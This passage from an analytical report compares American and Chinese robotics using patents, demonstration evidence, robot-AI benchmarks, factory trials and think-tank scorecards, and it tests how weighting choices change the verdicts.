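Patents were a better indicator, but gains in market share took years to follow. China took the lead in patents in 2015, when it still imported most of its robots. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market was 25 per cent in 2017 and 29 per cent in 2019, then almost doubled by 2024. The patents may not have caused the rise, since state support and low prices could explain both.

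Patents in a single field are a better test. CSET found that between 2005 and 2019 China led in patents for humanoid and industrial robots, while the United States led in medical, aerospace and military ones. There was little market for humanoids at the time, and Chinese companies now dominate it. The US lead in medical patents is weaker evidence that patents predict market leadership, because Intuitive already led in surgical robots in 2005.

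Patents are less useful for comparing companies. LexisNexis ranks Fourier, a Shanghai firm, first among humanoid start-ups by patent strength and Unitree fifth, although Unitree sells far more humanoids. Funding was no better a guide in 2025, when Figure raised over $1 billion but shipped far fewer robots than Unitree. It may be too early to judge, since Figure has had little time to spend the money.

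Expert opinion is another possible guide. South Korea's science evaluation institute, KISTEP, scores countries relative to the United States, which is set at 100. Byun reports that KISTEP raised China's score in autonomous manipulation from 79 to 90 between 2022 and 2024. Nobody can yet check that judgement against later sales, and the same patent counts may have influenced the experts.

These few cases support a rough order, from most to least useful:

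1. **Company patents in one field**, preferably with protection abroad. They have the best record, although large makers also file because they are already successful.
2. **Money that companies have spent on products and factories.** It is closest to production, but few companies publish it.
3. **Engineers working in the industry.** Every maker needs them, but the available data mostly describe AI researchers.
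4. **Highly cited papers.** They are a better guide to future research than to future sales.
5. **Total papers, total patent applications and announced state funds.** Universities and governments can increase all three without anyone building a better robot.

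## Test what the robots can do: demonstrations, benchmarks and factory trials

Patents and shipments don't show whether a robot can do useful work. More direct evidence ranges in strength from promotional videos to repeat orders from customers, and most public boasts about American and Chinese robots rest on the weaker kinds. No country consistently wins shared tests of robot AI. The few published factory results suggest that humanoids are still slower than people.

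### Six grades of evidence

| Grade, weakest first | What it can show | American example | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The robot did this at least once | Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt, January 2024 | UBTECH's rows of marching Walker S2 robots, November 2025 |
| Staged event | The robot works live in a prepared setting | Optimus serving drinks at a Tesla event, October 2024 | World Humanoid Robot Games, August 2026 |
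| Remotely operated demonstration | The body can make the movements | Boston Dynamics' Atlas at the CES trade show, January 2026 | Unitree's boxing robots, May 2025 |
| Shared benchmark on real robots | How often a model succeeds at set tasks | RoboArena | RoboChallenge |
| Trial at a customer's site | Output and failures in real work | Figure at BMW | UBTECH at Chinese car plants |
| Repeat order | The customer thinks the robot is worth paying for | Agility at Toyota's Canadian plant | AgiBot at Longcheer |

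Videos leave out the failed attempts. After posting a video of Optimus folding a shirt, Musk admitted that the robot could not yet do the task autonomously. When UBTECH released a video of its robots marching into shipping containers, the head of Figure suggested that many of them were computer-generated, and UBTECH responded with more footage. Even if the video is genuine, it doesn't show the robots working.

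A live event at least exposes some failures. At the Beijing games a robot's motor caught fire, while Galbot won its event with a full score and no remote operation, according to 齐 (2026), in *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*. The first thing to ask about any such event is whether people operated the robots remotely, because a remotely operated demonstration is good evidence about the motors and hands but not about the AI. If the company hides the remote operation, as critics accused Tesla of doing with its drinks-serving robots, the audience will credit the AI with a person's skill.

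Repeat orders are the best evidence because the customer has already seen the robot's costs and breakdowns. Toyota's Canadian subsidiary signed a commercial agreement for Agility's Digit in February 2026 after a year-long pilot. Longcheer, the electronics manufacturer that uses AgiBot's robots to inspect tablets, agreed in October 2025 to a purchase worth several hundred million yuan. Longcheer had invested in AgiBot earlier that year and benefits when AgiBot's sales rise, so an order from an unconnected customer would be more convincing.

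### From camera images to joint movements

Most of the models in the shared tests are vision-language-action models. Such a model works in a loop:

1. It divides each camera image into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction and usually with the robot's current joint angles.
2. A large neural network, which has usually learned from images and text on the web, relates these inputs to one another. This is how the model connects the word "mug" with the right part of the picture.
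3. An action module outputs a short sequence of target joint positions.
4. The robot's motor controllers move the joints towards those positions, the cameras take new images, and the loop starts again.

A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers to specify each action, so a model that plans 50 actions ahead outputs 700 numbers at once. *榜单之外* (许, 2026) reports that one team in a Shanghai contest had its model plan 50 actions but execute only 16 before taking a new observation. Executing fewer actions lets the robot correct itself sooner, but the model has to run more often.

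Some models choose each movement from a fixed list, much as a chatbot chooses the next word. Others, including the π series from the American company Physical Intelligence, start from random numbers and refine them in steps:

new plan = old plan + step size × v(old plan, images, instruction)

Here v is the correction that the network has learned to make. After about ten steps the random numbers have become a smooth movement.

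Engineers train the action module mainly on demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely while a computer records the images and joint positions. But small errors take the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. These errors affect long tasks most, because a robot that completes each step 95 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step task only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

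Engineers can also train robots in simulation. They run thousands of virtual robots at once, vary the friction and weights, and reward those that stay upright. Many humanoids learn to walk this way. Simulation is less useful for teaching robots to handle objects, because contact, cloth and liquids are hard to simulate accurately. AI models can generate training data too. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Humanoid 'Embodied Brain' Tops Industry Data Engine Leaderboard* describes a fairly small model that does this, with 1.3 billion parameters.

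Simulation is also useful for testing. NVIDIA reports that its simulated benchmark ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena, which uses real robots. Rankings may carry over from simulation to real robots better than success rates. In the Shanghai contest, teams that had qualified in simulation ran into changing light, a transparent box that the cameras could not read well, and arms that sagged when they reached forward.

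### The leading models and which are open

A model is usually called open if anyone can download its trained weights, even if the training data stay private. The main open American models in late 2026 are Physical Intelligence's π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Cosmos 3, and MolmoAct2 from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Chinese open models include LingBot-VLA 2.0 from Ant Group, G0.5 from Galaxea, and Spirit v1.5 from the Hangzhou start-up Spirit AI.

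Several prominent American models are closed, including Figure's Helix, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the software that runs Optimus. Physical Intelligence has announced newer models since π0.5, which dates from 2025. Outside testers therefore mostly compare recent Chinese models with whatever American companies have released. Without the closed models, these comparisons leave it unclear whether the United States leads.

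### What the shared tests have found

| Test | Who runs it | Named leader | Do US companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge | Dexmal, a Chinese robotics company, with Hugging Face | Spirit AI (China), January 2026 | The organisers and volunteers entered the π models |
| RoboArena | American universities, with Nvidia | Spirit AI (China), June 2026 | Nvidia does |
| RoboDojo | Academic researchers | Simate (China), September 2026 | No US leader reported |
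| RoboColosseum | Singaporean and American researchers, with Hugging Face and BitRobot | π0.5 and GR00T (US), October 2026 | The organisers tested their open models |

RoboChallenge's first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks on four kinds of robot arm. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that the model π0.5 succeeded 43 per cent of the time when they trained a separate version for each task. Volunteers trained a more general version, which succeeded only 18 per cent of the time. Comparing two models' scores therefore means little unless both were trained under the same rules.

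Spirit v1.5 overtook π0.5 in January 2026 with a success rate of 50.33 per cent, according to China Daily (2026). PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) notes that each model gets ten trials per task, so Spirit had 151 successes in 300 trials and π0.5 had 128. Spirit's lead was 7.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the trials were independent, so chance alone could explain it. 许 reports that the top score was close to 70 per cent by November. That is more than 25 points above the original π0.5 result, a lead far too large to be due to chance.

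The result could still partly reflect how much work went into tuning each model. A company that enters its own model will keep adjusting it, whereas an organiser who runs a rival's model may use standard settings. Entrants also run their models on their own computers, and Yakefu and colleagues concede that they cannot check which model is running or whether a person is helping. Leaderboards also don't always show which country a model comes from. Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, entered under the name "Lira_generalist", according to its *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026).

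The average also hides large differences between skills. *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Chen, 2026) gives the best success rate for each skill after almost 42,000 trials: 85 per cent for simple picking, 40 per cent for tasks with a sequence to remember, and 13 per cent for soft materials such as cloth. Chen is a manager at Dexmal, which also competes in this field. Dexmal took first place on RoboDojo in August (齐, *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时*, 2026), but Simate, another Chinese company, had replaced it by the end of September (Gasgoo, *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard*, 2026).

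RoboArena is better designed for comparing rivals, because an evaluator runs two unnamed models in turn on the same task and picks the better one. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports 1,924 points for Spirit v1.6 and 1,881 for Nvidia's model in June. On the usual rating scale, a 43-point gap means Spirit's model would win about 56 per cent of direct contests. But the essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that few evaluations supported Spirit's position and that some teams that had volunteered as evaluators had not finished their assigned comparisons. It concludes that no model clearly leads across the benchmarks.

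The most thorough recent test favours the United States. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in September and October 2026. It gave them the same 100 demonstrations of each task and then ran 25 trials per task, with five tasks for each kind of robot. The table shows the average success rates.

| Model | Country | Low-cost arm | Research arm | Two-armed robot | Unitree G1 humanoid |
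|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | United States | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | United States | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | United States | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 | China | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | China | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

An American model came first on all three kinds of arm, but the five models tested did not include those from Spirit AI and Dexmal, which led the other tests. No model completed any of the humanoid tasks, which included folding a towel and loading a washing machine. LingBot made the most partial progress on them, at 23.2 per cent, with GR00T half a percentage point behind.

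Robots succeeded much less often without training for the specific task. In 5,699 paired comparisons at homes, offices, factories and other sites, none of the five robot models succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category of task. MolmoAct2 did best in every category. Some of MolmoAct2's developers also helped create the benchmark, and on two of the robots all five models had trained on data from the MolmoAct2 project. These connections may have given MolmoAct2 an advantage, although it won none of the tests in the table.

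The same comparisons included three American general-purpose AI systems acting as robot controllers. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the research arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the low-cost arm and the two-armed robot. On average, they made 11 and 12 percentage points more progress than the specialised models they faced, while Grok 4.7 made less progress than those it faced. These results are evidence that American AI can control robots well, but not that it leads China's, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test a Chinese general-purpose system.

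*RoboColiseum* (2026) has nearly the same name as another benchmark, so an assessor who searches for one may quote the other's scores by mistake.

Test results can become outdated within months. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, such as hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. This result is consistent with the low scores in RoboColosseum, because a company that can practise one task and choose when to film it should do better than a model tested on an unfamiliar tabletop setup.

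### Factory trials, and what companies leave out

Benchmarks rarely run for a whole shift. Site trials can, but the companies that run them choose which numbers to publish.

| Robot and site | Work reported | Speed | Failures and help from people | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW, South Carolina | 1,250 hours; over 90,000 parts loaded | Target of 84 seconds per load | Targets of over 99% accuracy and no interventions per shift | Actual interventions, cost |
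| Agility's Digit at a GXO warehouse, Georgia | Over 100,000 boxes by November 2025 | No figure | No figure | Hours run, interventions |
| Tesla's Optimus in Tesla plants | Not in material use in January 2026 | No figure | No figure | Nearly everything |
| UBTECH's Walker S2 in factories | Stacking boxes, quality checks | 30–50% of a person's productivity | No figure | Hours run, interventions |
| AgiBot's A2-W at Fulin, an auto-parts maker | Over 800 boxes in three hours | About one box every 13 seconds, all robots combined | No errors reported | Results over full shifts |
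| Xiaomi's humanoid in its own car plant | Three hours fitting nuts | Kept up with a 76-second cycle | 90.2% success | Results over full shifts |

Figure published the fullest account. Its robots placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for conventional arms to weld, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars over about eleven months. They loaded three parts per car and averaged 72 parts an hour, or one complete load every 150 seconds. This is much slower than a steady 84-second pace, but the robots may have been waiting for the line. Figure also reported that the forearm failed more often than any other component.

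The accuracy target allows several failures per shift. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds per load contains about 430 loads, so a robot that succeeded 99 per cent of the time would miss about four. Unless the robot could fix these mistakes itself, a person would have to step in, and it would miss the other target of no interventions. Xiaomi's result implies a failure about every 13 minutes, which is too often for a robot to work unattended.

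Figure's history with BMW also shows why it is important to ask how many robots took part. In April 2025, Fortune reported that only one Figure robot was working at the plant at a time, although the company had spoken of a fleet. BMW has since moved to the newer Figure 03, according to Carscoops' *BMW's Newest American Worker Is A Robot That Looks Eerily Human* (2026). The decision to continue is a good sign, but eWeek's *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) still describes the work in South Carolina and Leipzig as testing.

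Digit moved 100,000 boxes between mid-2024 and November 2025, an average of only about 200 a day. A person moving one box every 20 seconds would match that daily average in a little more than an hour. Without knowing how many hours Digit worked, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was slow or mostly idle.

UBTECH's chief brand officer told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only on some tasks, and that the company was aiming for 80 per cent by 2027. *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (Carscoops, August 2026) suggests that carmakers' robots were still slower than people. A slow robot can still be worth buying. At 40 per cent of human speed, a robot that runs for 20 hours a day does as much as one person in an eight-hour shift. Whether it saves money depends on its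 price, its working life and how often someone has to help it.

AgiBot's result at Fulin comes from a livestream. Livestreams are harder to edit than recorded videos, but this one lasted less than half a shift. Fulin is AgiBot's partner in a joint venture, so its approval is weaker evidence than an independent customer's.

These trials don't support ranking one country above the other. Figure's trial is the longest of those with published hours, while the Chinese companies have been more open about success rates and speed. The most useful measure for comparing the trials would be the number of times a person had to step in per 100 hours of work, but none of the companies in the table has published it.

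### Conventional arms are still far more reliable

Conventional arms do most of the robotic work in both countries, and buyers judge them on precision, reliability and price. Precision usually means repeatability, or how closely an arm returns to the same point each time. Large welding arms typically repeat a position to within about 0.05 millimetres, while Figure's humanoid had to place parts to within 5 millimetres. Chinese makers such as Estun and Inovance advertise repeatability similar to Japanese and European arms. However, data sheets describe new robots, and repeatability can decline as gears wear.

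Reliability is harder to compare. The usual measure is mean time between failures, the total hours a fleet runs divided by its number of failures. ABB claims 400,000 hours for one of its large arms. China's robot plan for 2016 to 2020 set a target of 80,000 hours for Chinese robots, which the best Chinese arms may well have passed since. These figures are a maker's claim and an official target, and companies can define a failure differently.

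A robot arm's reliability rating describes how often arms in a fleet break down before they wear out, so a rating of 400,000 hours does not mean that one arm will run for 45 years. In a plant with 500 arms that each run 6,000 hours a year, that rating implies 7.5 failures a year, while a rating of 80,000 hours implies 37.5. If every failure stopped production for an hour and cost $10,000, the less reliable arms would cost the plant an extra $300,000 a year. That is $600 per arm each year, or $7,200 over 12 years. A Chinese arm with the lower rating would therefore still be the better purchase if it were $10,000 cheaper, unless stoppages cost much more, as they can on a car assembly line.

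This may help explain why Chinese suppliers did well in metalworking and general machinery before they made much progress in car plants. The comparison provides little evidence about American robot makers, because American factories buy most of their arms from Japanese and European companies.

### American brains and Chinese bodies

Analysts often say that American robots have better "brains" and Chinese robots better "bodies". VerWey uses "brain" for AI models, software and chips, and "body" for motors, sensors, batteries and other hardware.

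The claim that the United States leads in robot brains was probably more accurate in 2025 than it is now. π0.5 is still very strong for an older model, and American general-purpose systems performed well in RoboColosseum. But Spirit AI has beaten American models on two real-robot benchmarks, including one that Nvidia helped to build. The evidence supports at most a narrow American lead among open models. Closed American models may have a wider lead, but their owners would have to enter them in shared tests to prove it.

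The claim about bodies is correct on price and supply. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 Nvidia chose a Unitree body for its humanoid reference design, with hands from the Singaporean company Sharpa. This is stronger evidence than a video, since Nvidia could have picked an American partner. But it doesn't show that Chinese bodies last longer or work more precisely. No shared test measures how long humanoids run before they break, and the longest trial with published hours used an American robot.

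It is also hard to separate an AI model's performance from that of the robot it controls. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of the five models agreed across the four kinds of robot and got 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LingBot had the lowest average success rate across the arms but made the most progress on the humanoid. The tasks differed as well as the robots, so the hardware is not the only possible reason, but a model that is best on one robot may be mediocre on another.

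A fair test would run American and Chinese models on both an American and a Chinese humanoid, with the same tasks and amount of training. Skilled people would then operate both robots remotely. If they also failed a task, the likely problem would be the hardware, and if they succeeded where the models failed, it would be the models. *RoboDojo* (2026) already uses expert human operators as a reference for its 18 real-world tasks, so the method is practical. The test would require American companies to lend their humanoids, which most of them do not yet sell to outside laboratories.

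## Combine the indicators into a judgement: scorecards and how to test them

China installs about nine times as many factory robots as the United States, but American factories have more robots per worker, and neither country consistently wins shared tests of robot AI. Anyone who wants a single verdict has to decide how much weight to give each result.

Two American think tanks have published methods for reaching a judgement from such indicators. CSET's template organises the evidence without adding it up, while the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) scores both countries and names a leader. Changing SCSP's most doubtful scores does not alter its finding that China leads overall, but it may alter its finding that the United States leads in innovation.

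### CSET's template: four stages and no total

VerWey's primer for CSET ends with a template for assessing any emerging technology:

1. **Scope.** Define the technology and map its supply chain.
2. **National activity.** Find out who does the research, using papers, citations, patents and investment.
3. **Relative standing.** Identify the leading suppliers, the best current performance and any choke points, such as a part with only one supplier.
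4. **Trends.** Look for technical and legal obstacles, government policies, likely customers and whatever will set the pace of adoption.

The choice of scope affects every later stage. It decides, for example, whether driverless taxis and drones count towards either country's total.

The template builds on the method in *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) but covers only part of it. The research organisation RAND developed the method for the US Department of Defense. After comparing the two countries' technology, RAND held one-day workshops where military operators, engineers and regional specialists scored possible uses by their military value and how soon they could enter service. RAND recorded how much the participants disagreed, then asked intelligence agencies to help refine the results. A civilian assessor can't get that help from intelligence agencies but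 can easily record disagreement.

The template has no total score, so a strength in one area cannot cancel a weakness in another. But it gives no rule for settling conflicting evidence, so two analysts could fill it in with the same data and reach opposite verdicts. On patents, for example, VerWey cites both CSET's evidence of a large Chinese lead and a Bank of America finding that the United States had 34 per cent of the technology industry's robotics filings in late 2023 and China 24 per cent.

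### SCSP's scorecard: five categories scored from 1 to 5

SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* puts China ahead in four categories and the United States in one.

| Category | What it covers | Leader | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation leadership | Research and the best current performance | United States, narrowly | AI models for robots, simulation |
| Industrial capacity | Ability to produce at scale | China | Factories, parts, raw materials |
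| Market ecosystem | Customers and capital | China | Robot installations, though the United States leads in venture funding |
| Talent pipeline | Training and attracting people | China | About 100 new robotics degree courses, though the United States attracts more of the elite researchers |
| National leverage | Government support and alliances | China | Coordinated national policy |

The verdict concerns robotics for advanced manufacturing, not all robotics. SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) lists a separate scorecard for autonomous vehicles.

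For each category, SCSP's analysts choose metrics, give each one a high, medium or low weight, and score both countries. SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology* defines 1 as a negligible presence, 3 as the global industry standard and 5 as setting the global benchmark. The category score is a weighted average:

category score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

SCSP doesn't combine the five categories into one number, because it would have to assume how much each category matters. Its experts choose between "US lead", "contested" and "China lead". The standards for the two leads differ. A US lead requires a decisive advantage in both current capability and future trajectory, so that China would struggle to catch up within five years. A China lead requires either a dominant market position or superior technology, along with high barriers to an American recovery. China could therefore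 be rated the leader with a dominant market position but no technological edge, while the United States might not be. The difference in standards probably doesn't affect the robotics rating, because China leads four of the five categories, but it could affect a closer contest.

SCSP also has an interest in the result. It wants Washington to set up a technology competitiveness council and describes the scorecard as a proof of concept for that council's work. A warning that the United States is behind strengthens the case for the council. This interest is a good reason to recalculate the scores, but not to dismiss them.

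### Recalculating two of the categories

SCSP publishes its weights as words (low, medium and high), so anyone recalculating a category score has to choose numbers for them. If the weights are set to 1, 2 and 3, the scores in SCSP's appendix produce a market ecosystem score of about 3.4 for the United States and about 4.1 for China.

SCSP's robot density score is out of date. It ranks China above the United States using a Chinese figure that the IFR has since withdrawn. In the revised figures, from IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, the United States is well ahead. Swapping the two countries' density scores raises the American total to about 3.5 and lowers the Chinese total to about 3.9.

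China still leads, but by about 0.4 points instead of 0.7. China's lead on the other metrics is so large that density would need nearly four times its present weight for the United States to lead on the corrected scores.

The American lead in innovation is much less secure. The same weights give the United States about 4.0 and China about 3.7, and one of the metrics is an award chosen by an American trade publication, The Robot Report, on which SCSP scores the United States 5 and China 2. *50 most innovative robotics companies* (Crowe, 2025) lists about 30 American winners and only three with headquarters in China: Geek+, Libiao and LimX Dynamics. Many winners have nothing to do with advanced manufacturing, including Waymo's driverless taxi, which was robot of the year, NASA's Mars helicopter and a project that studies sperm whales. The list is better evidence of what American editors noticed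 than of which country makes the most innovative factory robots.

China's score for robot AI models could also be challenged, because Chinese models have led several shared tests. Raising it to 5 would be generous, since American models won the most thorough recent test, but doing so shows how much the result depends on this metric. The effect of either change depends on the metric's share of the category's total weight. The table starts from the totals of 4.0 and 3.7.

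| Metric's share of the weight | Without the award | China's AI score raised from 4 to 5 | China's AI score raised from 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | US leads by 0.16 | US leads by 0.25 | US leads by 0.20 |
| 10% | Level | US leads by 0.20 | US leads by 0.10 |
| 15% | China leads by 0.18 | US leads by 0.15 | Level |
| 20% | China leads by 0.38 | US leads by 0.10 | China leads by 0.10 |

In a category with eight metrics and an average weight of 2, a low-weight metric would have about 6 per cent of the total weight, a medium one 12.5 per cent and a high one 19 per cent. Dropping the award would leave a small American lead if its weight were low, but would put China ahead if its weight were medium. If the award had 5 per cent of the weight and AI models 15 per cent, dropping the award and also raising China's AI score by one point would leave the countries level. It would therefore be safer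 to describe innovation as "contested" than as a US lead.

### What a weighted average can hide

When a scorecard compares only two countries, each metric affects the result by its weight multiplied by the difference between their scores, so the weight alone doesn't show how much a metric matters. A low-weight award (weight 1) scored 5 to 2 in favour of the United States adds 3 points to the American side, as much as a high-weight metric (weight 3) on which the United States leads by one point. A metric on which the countries tie favours neither, whatever its weight.

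The same problem affects rankings of many countries. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that an indicator's real influence often differed greatly from its stated weight. Correlation between indicators is one cause. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all measured on a standard scale. If teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation of each indicator with the total is

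publications: 1 ÷ (3 + 2ρ)

teaching or administration: (1 + ρ)² ÷ (3 + 2ρ)

At ρ = 0.7, these are 0.23 and 0.66, so teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the dean gave them equal weight.

Robotics scorecards are prone to double counting because many indicators rise together. A country that installs many robots usually also has a large stock of them, a large home market and many parts makers. SCSP lowers the weight of a metric that largely repeats another, but its five categories still aren't independent. Chinese industrial policy counts directly under national leverage and also helps to explain China's factories, installations and degree courses. China's lead of four categories to one therefore overstates how many separate pieces of evidence favour it.

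Correlation doesn't always mean double counting, however. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard guide to such indices, gives the example of firms' internet use and website ownership, which were closely correlated but may describe different things. Analysts have to check what each indicator measures before removing one.

SCSP also lowers a metric's weight when the data are poor, which confuses the metric's importance with how easy it is to measure. The OECD handbook warns that weighting by data quality can favour whatever is readily available. In robotics, that would shift weight from hours of useful work, which hardly any company publishes, to shipments, which many firms count. It is better to keep the weight and report a range of possible scores.

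New publications can contain old figures. VerWey's February 2026 primer puts total humanoid shipments in the hundreds, although research firms counted between 13,000 and 18,000 for 2025 alone. Timing also affects trends. SCSP may judge one metric by its change over a year and another by its change over a decade, so a weighted count of trends can combine a recent reversal with a much older rise.

Expert scores can also favour the country where the experts work, because people know the companies and laboratories around them best. SCSP consults several experts from industry and universities to limit individual bias, but this doesn't help if they all share a blind spot. Adding Japanese, German and South Korean specialists, who know both countries as customers and competitors, would be a better check. Publishing the spread of their scores would show readers which judgements were close.

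Averages can hide a critical dependence, which is their most serious fault for robotics. Suppose one country scores 5 for four essential parts and 1 for the fifth, while another scores 4 for all five. The first country has the higher average, 4.2 to 4.0. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, is more sensitive to the low score and puts the first country behind, 3.6 to 4.0. But even 3.6 is far too high if losing the fifth part would stop production.

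Both countries have weaknesses of this kind. American makers rely on Chinese rare-earth magnets, and *Embodied AI*, a report by the German China think tank MERICS, describes the Chinese humanoid sector as dependent on Nvidia's chips and software. An assessor should list these dependencies next to the scores, because an average can't show them properly, whatever the weights.

### Assessments that weigh the evidence differently

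ITIF puts far more weight on sales and adoption than on invention. Its July 2026 article reports that major Chinese companies sold 12,868 humanoids in 2025, while American ones sold 450, a ratio of nearly 29 to one. It also notes that the United States supplied only 5.4 per cent of the world's robot exports in 2022. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?* (2024) credits America with many innovative start-ups and strong software, but argues that innovation doesn't always lead to production and sales, especially when foreign rivals can copy quickly and charge less.

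SCSP's category scores can be used to calculate how heavily innovation would have to be weighted to put the United States ahead. The United States leads by 0.3 points in innovation and trails by 0.7 in market ecosystem. Innovation would have to count 2.3 times as much as market ecosystem just to offset that gap, or 1.3 times as much after the density correction, and China would still lead in the three remaining categories. Someone who thinks robotics will depend mainly on AI models could reasonably give innovation enough weight to reverse the result, but would have to explain why factories, parts and customers matter so little.

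ITIF and SCSP agree that China is ahead, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both want a national robotics strategy for the United States and both have used the IFR's old density figures. ITIF's reliance on sales is also a weakness, because a country can sell thousands of humanoids while depending on a foreign company for their computers.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, avoids the weighting problem by assessing adoption, domestic production and innovation separately. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* notes that China is progressing at different speeds in each. Separate findings are harder to summarise, but a reader who cares only about production can find the answer without undoing someone else's weights.

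### A one-page method

The steps below use one claim as an example: China is ahead of the United States in the use of factory robots.

1. **State the claim.** Name the countries, the kind of robot and the meaning of "ahead". This claim is about use, so patents and humanoid sales don't belong in the test.

2. **Choose the indicators and weights before looking up the results.** Write down a reason for each one. Otherwise it is easy to find a reason for including whatever favours the expected winner.

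3. **Record the date and source of every figure.** Use the same year and definition for both countries where possible, and mark any exceptions.

4. **Put the figures on a common scale.** One common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1. With only two countries, a lead of 1 per cent would then count as much as a ninefold lead. A 1-to-5 rubric also loses much of the difference. A simple alternative is to add the two countries' figures together and calculate China's share.

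| Indicator | Year | China | United States | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots installed | 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 90% |
| Robots in use | 2025 | about 2.3 million | just over 400,000 | 85% |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 2025 | 193 | 323 | 37% |
| Robots per $1 billion of manufacturing value added | 2024 | about 430 | about 135 | 76% |

5. **Vary the weights and remove each indicator in turn.** With equal weights, China's average share is 72 per cent. Removing one indicator at a time gives results between 66 and 84 per cent, and China falls below half only if density has more than 70 per cent of the weight. The result is therefore robust to the choice of weights, though an error in the robot stock would affect three of the four indicators. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) is a good model for published tests. It compares its own weights with equal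 ones and ordinary averages with geometric ones, and finds that the choice matters for a few countries, especially in the middle of the ranking.

6. **Report the profile alongside any total.** The 72 per cent alone would hide the American lead in robots per worker. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends asking whether a single total is justified at all when rankings are sensitive to the method, and publishing the separate indicators beside it. For a claim about making robots, the profile should also list any foreign part that could stop production.

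## Check the wider claims about AI and space

Judgments about robotics often become part of a larger claim that a country leads in advanced technology as a whole. People who make this claim treat strength in robotics as evidence of strength in AI, or the reverse, and some also cite space missions. Stronger AI helps a country's robot makers, but less than they assume, because companies in other countries can use many of the same models. Counts of factory robots are weak evidence of a country's strength in AI and almost no evidence of its strength in space.

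### What each claim assumes

In the *Report on the Work of the Government*, Premier Li Qiang (2026) told China's national legislature in March that the country had "led the way" in AI, biomedicine, robotics and quantum technology in 2025. Two sentences later he mentioned Tianwen-2, an asteroid probe, but he only listed these achievements and drew no conclusion from them. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, went further in a January commentary, citing humanoid robots and Tianwen-2 together as signs that China is "a primary architect of the next industrial revolution".

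American versions of the claim are usually warnings. In March 2025, the trade body A3 argued that without a national robotics strategy the United States would lose the AI race as well as the robotics race (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Fenkell (2026), who works for Scale AI, an American company that sells training data, told Congress in *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* that the United States leads in models and chips but that China's lead in data and deployment will decide the outcome. At a hearing in April, according to Nextgov, lawmakers worried instead that the United States was keeping its lead in AI while giving up robotics, which makes sense only if a country can lead in one without the other.

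Musk has linked robotics, AI and space. On 20 August 2026 he reposted his 2011 forecast that SpaceX, his rocket company, would beat its American, European and Russian rivals and then face China in a final contest. He added that China was by far the strongest competitor in AI too, according to IT之家's *全球首富马斯克：在AI领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026). The same day, International Business Times' *Elon Musk Calls China 'By Far' the Biggest AI and Robotics Rival* (2026) discussed SpaceX's new rocket competitors alongside Musk's January remarks on humanoids, in which he cited China's manufacturing and AI as reasons to expect strong Chinese robots.

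The most detailed argument is in *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The report argues that progress in one Chinese industry quickly leads to progress in neighbouring ones. For example, electric cars drew on China's existing battery industry and then helped the country develop better batteries and the laser sensors that autonomous machines use.

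| Inference | Who makes it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A country with better AI will have better robots | Musk, about China | Holds if its robot makers can get the best models and build reliable hardware |
| The country with more robots at work will win in AI | Fenkell, A3 | Holds at most for robot AI, and only if the robots gather varied data that developers can use |
| Strength in one industry spreads to its neighbours | USCC | Holds where the industries share parts and suppliers |
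| Robots and space missions are signs of a single national lead | CGTN | Fails |

### Which country has the stronger AI models

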